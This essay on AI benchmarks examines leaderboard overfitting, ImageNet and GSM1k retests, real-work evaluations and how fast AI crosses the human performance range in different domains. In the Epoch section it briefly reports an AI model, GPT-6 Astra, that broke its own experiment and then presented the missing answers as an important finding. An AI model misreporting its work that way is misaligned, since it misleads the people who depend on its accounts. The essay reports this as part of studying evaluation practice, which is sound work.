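Koch and Peterson examined whether researchers were using a narrower range of methods. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches, and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. Work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to grow rapidly in 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

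A method that appears in the same number of papers each year loses share as the field grows. If 200 papers a year use it while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000, its share falls from 10% to 2.5%. But keyword counts probably exaggerate the decline, since researchers tend to stop mentioning a method in their abstracts once it becomes an ordinary tool. Counting "deep learning" as one approach also hides the great variety of designs it covers.

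Benchmarks alone don't easily explain why neural networks came to dominate the field. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods competed on benchmarks without any of them taking over. Koch and Peterson accept this. They argue that neural networks pulled ahead because they made better use of graphics chips and very large datasets, and that companies that owned both had little reason to try other methods. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance" because some improvement was guaranteed.

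Their later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled. The networks were also hard to understand, so it was difficult to judge them except by benchmarks. Koch and Peterson think this sped up progress enormously but discouraged work on methods with other strengths, such as being easy to explain or needing little data.

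Supporters of benchmarks can accept most of that history and still think the trade-off was worthwhile. A newcomer could download the data, beat the record and be taken seriously without the approval of an established school. Koch and Peterson themselves say that rival schools of AI had spent three decades unable to settle their disagreements before benchmarks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared researchers who reject a working method for lack of a theory to someone who looks for lost keys only under the street light.

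### Ideas that score badly at first

The main worry on the other side is that benchmarks may hold back ideas that need years of work before they can compete. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that a new approach has to match rivals that have had years of tuning and have software and hardware built around them. Researchers had proposed neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the 2010s. Around 2000 the field also turned from neural networks to support vector machines, a simpler method that was then scoring better.

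These examples are weaker than they appear. Neural networks were hard to train in 2000, and more funding might have achieved little until computers improved. They had also fallen out of favour before, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a damning book about them in 1969, and no benchmark was involved. Expert opinion deprived them of support for longer than benchmark scores later did, and a benchmark revived interest in them in 2012, as one had done for hidden Markov models in 1987.

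So benchmarks seem to help unfashionable methods that already work and hold back methods that do not work yet. Papers on the second kind can sometimes still get through peer review. Lotfi and colleagues mention the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

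Critics can name only neglected ideas that eventually succeeded, because nobody knows which ones disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. That is a fair argument for keeping some variety, but it can't be used to estimate how much progress the field has lost. They also cite evidence that AI research has concentrated on fewer themes, but acknowledge that computing costs and the structure of the industry contributed. Another study they cite, of 41 million papers, found that AI tools narrow the range of topics scientists pursue. That study is about the use of AI in science, so it provides little evidence about benchmarks.

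They suggest that conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for performance, and choose partly at random among papers of similar quality. Following the randomly chosen papers for ten years could help settle the matter by showing how much useful work the normal process turns away.

### Good rankings, unreliable scores

Hardt accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks but still thinks they worked. The order of models on one image benchmark largely held on others, although their accuracy figures did not. By statistical theory, the results should have become worthless, because researchers had put the test data on the internet and competed over it for years instead of keeping it hidden.

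If he is right, a benchmark can guide research well and still mislead forecasters. A laboratory choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, but measuring how quickly AI crosses the human skill range requires the scores themselves, which do not carry over.

Hardt thinks even the rankings may no longer be reliable. Modern language models train on much of the internet, so one may beat another merely because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leaders. And as models become more capable than the people who grade them, it gets harder to know which answers are right.

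Recent critics disagree about how to fix benchmarking. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for a single, continuously updated system with quality controls like those of major school examinations. Lotfi and colleagues want several competing standards, especially for goals such as making AI safe or interpretable, where people do not yet agree on what counts as success. A benchmark for such a goal would speed up progress towards whichever definition became popular first. The two proposals suit different problems. Central control makes sense when the goal is clear and cheating is the main concern, as it was for DARPA.

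Quick saturation adds to the pressure for change. According to Lotfi and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that saturation is now normal. Researchers usually respond by building another benchmark.

### What companies leave unpublished

Publication counts are a poorer measure of AI research than they were in 2018, because much of the work no longer appears in papers. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, and spending by Google, Microsoft and Meta at $20 billion or more. A count of papers weights a student project the same as a $100 million training run, and leaves out work that companies don't publish.

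In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the concentration that Koch and colleagues found, because the two studies counted different things. Academics need a benchmark that reviewers will recognise, while a company can pick whichever tests make its new model look good. Even so, a few benchmarks appeared widely in 2025, including the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Baack and colleagues classed ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part.

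Companies also increasingly write the benchmarks. Of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% at universities. The industry share was 64.5% for benchmarks that Western developers highlighted. Of the 40 datasets from 2018 that Ott and colleagues examined, 33 had a first or last author from a university or public institution, and only 11 had one from a company.

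Announcements are a biased record of where developers put their effort. A developer that tests a model on 200 benchmarks and publishes the 20 largest gains will make progress look faster than it was on the full set. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that a few companies also tested models privately on a public leaderboard before deciding what to disclose, which lets them publish the luckiest result. Baack and colleagues left out technical papers and the model cards that often accompany a release, so some less flattering scores may have been public elsewhere. To learn where the effort goes, researchers would need companies' internal records of staff time and computing power for each task.

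## Do gains on the target carry over? Retests on fresh material

Even a company that published every score could overstate what its models can do, because a model may do better on a well-known test than on new questions of the same kind. Researchers check for this by collecting new questions and testing the same models on them.

Scores on an old test can be too high for several reasons. Developers who try many models on the same questions end up choosing some that suit those questions by luck. Questions and answers on the internet can get into a model's training data. A model can also exploit quirks of the test, such as a background that gives away what is in a photograph. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists such problems among the standard complaints and notes that critics find the results especially misleading when used to compare humans with machines.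 CASP's blind design largely avoids reuse and leaks, but most benchmarks lack this protection.

### How much luck can add

Suppose an entrant answers a contest's 4,000 hidden yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. One entry will score 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. The best of 1,000 such entries will score about 52.6%, and the best of a million only about 53.8%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the general rule. If k entries are fixed in advance, the chance that any of their scores on n questions is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). To keep that bound constant as k grows, ε only has to increase with the square root of the logarithm of k. This is why multiplying the number of coin-flippers by a thousand gains so little.

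An entrant who adapts to the scores can do much better. In an attack that Blum and Hardt describe, the entrant submits 1,000 random sets of answers, keeps the 500 or so that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on every question. Each of the kept sets is right only about 50.6% of the time, but the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting entry would score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions. With 4,000 random sets, its leaderboard score would be about 71%. The error from this attack grows with the square root of the number of entries divided by the number of test questions, so four times as many entries roughly double it.

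Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. In their simulations, the attack badly distorted a leaderboard run under Kaggle's rules, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

Real contestants rarely do anything like this. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs and found little sign that teams had tuned their programs to the leaderboard. They suggest that people who keep a new model only when it clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible damage from reusing a test set is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

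The best evidence from practice comes from *A metaanalysis of overfitting in machine learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), which compared public leaderboards in 120 Kaggle contests with the final, private rankings, which use separate data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning that public scores were seldom much too high. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise together, though both vary considerably.

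These results may be too reassuring as a guide to other benchmarks, because Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and its contests end. By contrast, researchers had competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years before anyone built a close copy to check the scores.

### ImageNet and the trained human

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. AlexNet, a deep neural network, won in 2012 by about 11 percentage points.

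AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares the programs with people:

| Program or person | Wrong after five guesses |
|---|---|
| Best program, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Median of five untrained people | 19% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |
| Best program, 2013 | 11% |
| Best program, 2014 | 7% |
| Better of two trained people | 5.1% |
| Best single network, 2015 | 4.5% |

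On these figures, programs took three years to go from matching untrained people to matching a trained person. AI Impacts estimates that they had taken more than 14 years to match untrained people. srconstantin plotted the logarithm of the error, so that each halving counts equally, and found roughly steady improvement from 2010 to 2016 apart from a jump in 2012.

The human figures are less reliable than the machine ones. The untrained people were AI Impacts staff and a few friends, who worked without a time limit and got between 74% and 89% right. If the best of their scores counts as beginner level, programs reached that level in 2013 and took two years to cross the human range.

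The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person, who practised on a few hundred photographs and then labelled 1,500 new ones. The margin of error from chance alone is about 1.1 points either way, so the network with a 4.5% error rate in 2015 may not have been better. Nobody competes seriously at labelling ImageNet photographs, and someone who did might make fewer errors.

The test also rewards knowledge that most people have no reason to acquire. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the organisers included 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder. They also cite an estimate that about a fifth of the photographs have more than one plausible label, though only one counts as correct. A person can therefore see what is in a picture and still be marked wrong. Much of the difference between trained and untrained people may have come from learning the list of categories, so the point at which machines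 overtook people is weak evidence of how fast machines learned to see.

### New photographs, lower scores

To find out whether the programs' scores would hold up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took them from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and from about the same years. They also gave online workers nearly the same instructions for choosing suitable pictures. Then they tested dozens of existing programs on both sets, including these:

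| Program | Right on first guess, original photographs | Right on first guess, new photographs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. PNASNet, the best program on the original photographs, came third on the new ones, almost level with the leader.

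A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. Each point gained on the old photographs therefore went with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. The newest programs lost the least accuracy on the new photographs. If researchers had been tuning their programs to the old photographs, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where older programs lost up to 15 points and the best lost only 3. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have inflated every program's score by about the same amount.

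The researchers suspected that the new photographs were simply harder. To test this, they chose photographs from the same pool in three ways, using the share of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its category.

| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
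| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points depending on the set used. That difference is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it.

Even the set meant to match the original was harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical bias. For example, if 60% of all workers would pick a certain photograph, there is a 38% chance that at least seven out of ten will pick it, making it seem clearer than it is. When a pool contains more unclear photographs than clear ones, such errors make the new set harder on average. After measuring again and correcting for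 this bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but otherwise as unlike it as possible, with pictures selected automatically by their captions. They trained well-known network designs afresh on it. According to Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs' ranking and their relative improvements over one another were exactly the same as on ImageNet. This shows that the designs carry over to other pictures, but not whether a network already trained on ImageNet would.

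### How much later the crossing might have come

Recht and colleagues equate the drop with about five years of progress. Given five guesses per photograph, the best program of 2018 was right on 96% of the old photographs and 90% of the new ones, and the 2013 contest winner had already reached 89% on the old ones. But the number of years depends on how fast scores were rising. Between 2013 and 2014 they rose by 4 points, and at that pace a 6-point drop would equal a year and a half of progress.

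A drop in scores on new photographs, whether for models or for people, affects the comparison between them. The dates below are rough estimates that assume people do as well on the new photographs as on the old.

| Test | Programs pass untrained people | Programs pass the trained person |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2012 | 2015 |
| New photographs, as scored | About 2013 | After 2018 |
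| New photographs, with Engstrom's correction | 2012 | Unclear, 2015 or later |

The last row also assumes that the correction removes the same share of the drop when programs have five guesses. The best program of 2018 would then have an error rate of about 6%, too close to the trained person's 5.1% to tell which did better.

If the whole drop is real, the retest lengthens the crossing from three years to more than five, but if most of it is not, the length may not change at all. The end date moves more than the start date because progress was slower by then. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that programs found hardest as on the original ones, which supports the assumption about people. Nobody seems to have checked that assumption on the new ImageNet photographs at the time.

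### Language models on new questions

Leaks are a bigger worry with language models. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for them in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

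A larger gap appeared when researchers asked models to write proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, soon after students sat the exam in March. Several of the models had done well on competitions that ask only for a number, but nearly all earned less than 5% of the points on the proofs. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter.

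Memorisation can't explain all of that gap, because those other competitions had also included recent problems. The earlier scores were a fair measure of how well models find answers, but a poor measure of how well they prove them. A model can find the right number by guessing a pattern from small cases, without justifying every step as a proof requires.

The March failures did not mark a lasting limit. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, though these were not the models that had failed in March. The First Proof tests of 2026 repeated the pattern with unpublished research problems.

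Flaws in a test can make scores too high or too low. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found flaws in three, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

### From test questions to paid work

Some of the newest retests give models whole projects. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

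Fable 5 had scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so its mathematics score was a very poor guide to how many freelance projects it could finish. But the best result on those projects had risen about sixfold in nine months. Some of that rise came from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety says it improved for the later tests.

Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3,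 a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

Hong and colleagues think the models may have met the easier criteria first, so the 65% doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models were good at coding and data analysis but worse at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

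In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported on another six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

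Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. On ImageNet, by contrast, models scored lower on fresh material but kept almost the same ranking. With so few tasks, some of the 17-point gap may be due to chance or to which tasks Epoch chose.

The finding that no model met the standard also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If organisers keep removing tasks that models can do, the pass rate could stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work.

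### When a retest only delays the date

Reuse and leaks seem to explain only a small part of the progress on the best-studied tests. On ImageNet, the unexplained drop was 3.6 points, while scores rose by more than 26 points from AlexNet to the best program of 2018. Kaggle contests showed little overfitting, and the leading models lost little on GSM1k. The problem may be much worse for weaker models and less careful tests.

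The gaps are far larger when the retest requires something that the original test did not score, such as a proof or a finished piece of work. No standard amount can be subtracted from benchmark scores to correct for these gaps, because they close at such different speeds. Models closed much of the gap in olympiad proofs within four months, while driverless cars took many years to go from finishing a race to running as a taxi service. A gain can also hold up on fresh data without being useful, as with the winning blend that Netflix never deployed.

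If scores on the new material keep rising, a retest only delays the date when systems reach a given score. On ImageNet, scores rose slightly more on the new photographs than on the old ones, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen so far. Epoch's results are mixed. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's leading model improved from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

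Progress on whole pieces of work may look sudden, as it did in the desert races. Suppose a model has to meet all 20 of a task's criteria to complete it. If it meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task about 2% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% per criterion, it will succeed 82% of the time. Real failures tend to occur together, which would make the rise more gradual.

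## Focused and unfocused domains compared

Even if every score in the earlier cases is accurate and would hold up on fresh material, a forecaster can go wrong by assuming that AI will improve as quickly at work nobody has turned into a contest as it did at chess or olympiad mathematics. Measuring that error requires comparing focused domains with unfocused ones, but hardly anyone has recorded AI's progress in the unfocused ones.

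### Fifty years, sixteen or five

Suppose it takes 100 units of effort to get AI from beginner to expert level in some domain. If researchers put in 2 units a year, this takes 50 years. If a contest raises their effort to 20 units a year, it takes 5 years.

That assumes ten times the effort brings ten times the progress. In practice, teams duplicate one another's work and use up the easiest ideas first. If progress rises with the square root of effort, ten times the effort makes progress only about 3.2 times as fast (√10), and the crossing takes about 16 years. More generally, if progress rises with effort to the power a, the tenfold increase cuts 50 years to 50/10^a years. When researchers are waiting for data, as those studying RNA seem to be, a may be close to zero.

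The timing of the extra effort also matters. If it comes only after 40 years, when 80 of the 100 units are done, the last 20 units take one year instead of ten. The whole crossing takes 41 years and looks slow, but its final fifth looks sudden. Chess and Go were a little like this, because IBM and DeepMind joined late.

A contest can appear to speed up research without adding any effort. Suppose organisers offer a prize in a domain where researchers have already done 90 of the 100 units of work needed. At the old pace of 2 units a year, somebody wins after 5 years. Starting from zero with ten times the effort would also take 5 years. Someone who knew only the dates of the announcement and the win could not tell whether the contest had sped up research tenfold or not at all.

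But organisers don't always pick problems that are ready to be solved. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, researchers targeted the video game StarCraft II mostly because it is popular and hard for AI. Choosing problems for their difficulty should make crossings look slower.

| What happens | Measured crossing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A contest brings more effort | Shorter, because progress really is faster | AlphaFold |
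| Organisers choose a nearly solved problem | Shorter, if measured from the announcement | The invented prize above |
| Organisers choose a problem that is hard for computers | Longer | StarCraft II |
| Records begin while programs are weak | Longer | Chess |
| Records begin near expert level | Shorter | Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease |
| Reused or leaked questions inflate scores | Shorter, if scores reach expert level too early | Possibly ImageNet |
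| Competition makes the best people better | Longer | Chess |
| A list includes only finished crossings | Shorter on average | AI Impacts' collection |

Competition among people widens the range of human skill. Thousands of people study chess full time, so programs had to improve more to beat the best of them than to beat the best person on record at labelling photographs.

These effects don't predictably cancel out. In chess, early records lengthened the measured crossing much more than IBM's money shortened it, but in a domain whose records began late, the late start would make the crossing look shorter.

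### AI Impacts' collection as a sample

Forecasters looking for past cases of AI crossing the range of human performance often start with AI Impacts, which has published estimates for six domains. Its index, *Range of human performance*, lists all of them except ImageNet.

| Domain | Years from beginner to top level | What drew researchers | Weakest part of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 | Tournaments, prizes and matches | Strength of the earliest programs |
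| Go | More than 30 | Tournaments, prizes and matches | Date of reaching beginner level |
| English draughts | About 38 | A famous early program, later a title match | Both dates |
| StarCraft | About 21 | Tournaments for programs, later DeepMind's matches | Date of reaching beginner level |
| ImageNet | 3 | A yearly contest | Human scores |
| Diabetic retinopathy | About 10, starting just below expert level | Medical need, a market and a Kaggle contest in 2015 | No beginner phase |

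Some of these figures, such as the dates for draughts, rest on little evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes its data mostly from Wikipedia and describes that data as somewhat unreliable. It dates beginner-level play to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television, and the evidence that the program played well includes a rise in IBM's share price.

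In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. Nealey did not win that title until four years later, so anyone who relied on the publicity would have overestimated the skill the program had shown.

The end date is also doubtful. In 1994 the checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so Chinook took the title without beating him. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play leads to a draw and worked out how to achieve it. If the crossing ended with that proof, it took about 51 years instead of 38.

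Far fewer people seem to have worked on draughts than on chess, yet draughts programs reached the top level of play in about the same time or a little sooner. This could mean that extra attention does not help much, or that draughts needed less of it because it is a much simpler game.

StarCraft's crossing starts in 1998, when the game came out. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs that a program could have beaten a new player from the beginning. The crossing ends with a different game, the sequel StarCraft II, at which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. How good AlphaStar was also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

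Diabetic retinopathy is a disease that damages the back of the eye. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that the earliest systems for detecting it were already just below expert level, and that AI took around ten more years to reach that level. This was slow compared with ImageNet, because those ten years covered only a small part of the human performance range. A forecaster who counted them as a full crossing of the range would make AI progress at reading eye scans look much faster than it was.

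Expert-level performance in a study also didn't guarantee the same performance in clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on images from 23,724 US veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

This is the least focused of the six domains, since people wanted the software for its own sake. But several companies sell the software and the domain has had a Kaggle contest, so it has hardly been neglected. AI Impacts' collection therefore has no clear example of an unfocused domain.

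The collection may also favour quick crossings. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* quotes a research prompt in which AI Impacts asks for crossing times in "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". That excludes every skill where the crossing is still under way.

Suppose, for example, that half of all skills take AI 10 years to cross and half take 60, and that researchers begin work on them at an even rate from 1950 to 2020. In 2020, a list of completed crossings will include the fast ones that began by 2010 but only the slow ones that began by 1960. Six out of seven entries will be fast, so the average on the list will be about 17 years, although the average for all skills is 35.

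Programs that summarise text took more than 47 years to get from the first attempt, in 1958, to beginner level, and another 14 to reach average human level. The start and end points are hard to compare, because the early programs copied out important sentences and the later ones wrote new ones. Poker had tournaments and professional opponents, and programs still took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable at one two-player version. On these figures, summarisation, the less famous task, was slower to reach even average level, but two cases can't show that fame made the difference.

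### Arimaa and RoboCup

The board game Arimaa comes closer to a test, because it had a prize but few researchers. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented it in response to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. According to Harvard's engineering school, he wanted a game that was easy for people to master but hard for computers to play well. Arimaa uses an ordinary chess set, but a turn can include up to four steps, so a player usually has thousands of options per turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

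Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 in 2003 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020. Under the rules on Arimaa's website, a program had to beat three selected players, each in a match of at least three games. According to the website, people would remain the best players for years to come.

Sharp, a program written by David Wu alone, won the Arimaa challenge in April 2015, twelve years after it began, by seven games to two. One or two people had written each of the top three programs at that year's Arimaa computer championship. The prize was a tenth of the Fredkin Prize for chess and less than a hundredth of the top Ing Prize for Go.

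The few programmers who worked on Arimaa had decades of research on game-playing programs to draw on, and computers vastly faster than those of the 1950s. If progress depended only on the effort put into Arimaa itself, they should have needed far longer than the chess community did, but much of their progress in effect came from earlier work on chess. Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, credits better judgement of positions and a more selective search, which is close to the skill that McCarthy had accused chess programmers of neglecting.

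The human players were also at a disadvantage because nobody had more than about thirteen years' experience of the game, while chess players could draw on centuries of theory. With more professionals, the best human would probably have been stronger and the crossing longer. Arimaa therefore shows that a crossing can be quick without a large field, though a large field may still make a difference.

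RoboCup, a yearly tournament for football-playing robots, has had far more entrants and has gone much longer without reaching its goal. Its founders held the first one in 1997 and aim to have humanoid robots beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. In 2026 robots still play mainly against other robots, and no team is close to playing professional footballers on equal terms.

RoboCup's deadline is 24 years away, and its founders deliberately chose a distant goal, so not having reached it yet isn't a failure. The slow progress also doesn't show that contests are useless in robotics, because it might have been slower without the tournament. A footballing robot needs good motors, batteries and balance as well as software, and teams can't test it millions of times overnight as they can a chess program. Still, RoboCup shows that decades of focus need not produce a quick crossing, and lists of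 finished crossings leave it out because it hasn't finished.

### Rates of improvement in different domains

Researchers can compare how quickly AI is improving in different domains without waiting for crossings to finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR assumes that a model's odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. In its usual formula, the odds are e^(0.6 × log₂(h/t)), where h is the model's time horizon and t is the task's length. A model with a 100-minute horizon therefore has odds of e^(−1.2), or about 0.3 to 1, on a 400-minute task, which is a 23% chance of success.

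METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this approach to existing scores in several domains:

| Domain | Time horizon in early to mid 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Mostly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
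| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Moving from one-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks requires about nine doublings of task length. That would take a little over two years at the three months per doubling that METR found for one set of mathematics contest problems, and about 15 years at 20 months per doubling.

Lack of attention can't explain why progress in driving was slower. Few AI problems have had more money or publicity, from the DARPA races to driverless taxis. METR measured driving differently, by how far the cars go between failures, and used only one company's data.

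But driving was the only domain in which METR measured performance in real use, and it also showed the slowest progress. One would expect this if benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress. With a single case, nobody can tell whether the cause was the lack of a benchmark or something about driving.

Computer use provides better evidence about domains that lag behind. Models were roughly two years behind their performance in software and mathematics, but were improving about as fast. One reason for the lag was inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of failures on one benchmark, according to its creators. If other weak domains behave the same way, models may appear to progress through a lagging domain about as fast as through a leading one, only later.

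METR had too few such domains to know whether that pattern is general. It warns that people may build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress in the following months, which would bias its results towards fast-moving domains. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, so companies can easily train models on similar tasks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data.

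METR also set aside tests where longer tasks were not much harder for models, including questions about videos. That was reasonable for its method, but it leaves out skills that don't fit the measure. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Famous and obscure problems in mathematics

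Mathematics has thousands of open problems, some famous and some almost forgotten, so researchers can compare, within one field, problems that have received different amounts of attention. In 2026, AI began solving these problems fast enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which is a direct measure of attention. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, fell on 20 November to an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models.

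OpenAI's release in October covered a much wider range. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. Of those results, 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases.

Part of the release allows a rough comparison between prominent and less prominent problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 problems on a "top 500" list. Language models produced the ranking by comparing pairs of problems on importance, which includes fame (ProofAtlas, *Top 500 Open Math Problems*, 2026). If OpenAI posed all 500, its model got results on 18% of them and on 8% (282) of the other 3,500. If it posed fewer of the 500, the share for prominent problems was higher.

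| Set of problems | Size | Resolved, or with results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mentioned in papers (djbinder) | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Top 500 problems in OpenAI's release | At most 500 | 90 | At least 18% |
| Other problems OpenAI posed | At least 3,500 | 282 | At most 8% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 68 | 2 | 3% |

On this evidence, prominent problems did at least twice as well as the rest. That is surprising at first, because a problem usually becomes famous after many good mathematicians have failed to solve it.

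One explanation is that those mathematicians left behind partial results and methods that a model could combine. Companies also have more to gain from a famous result, so they may try harder. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for its October result on the Riemann hypothesis, a result that ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions could lie. Selective publication could also explain some of the gap, since a solved special case may be worth releasing only if the problem is famous.

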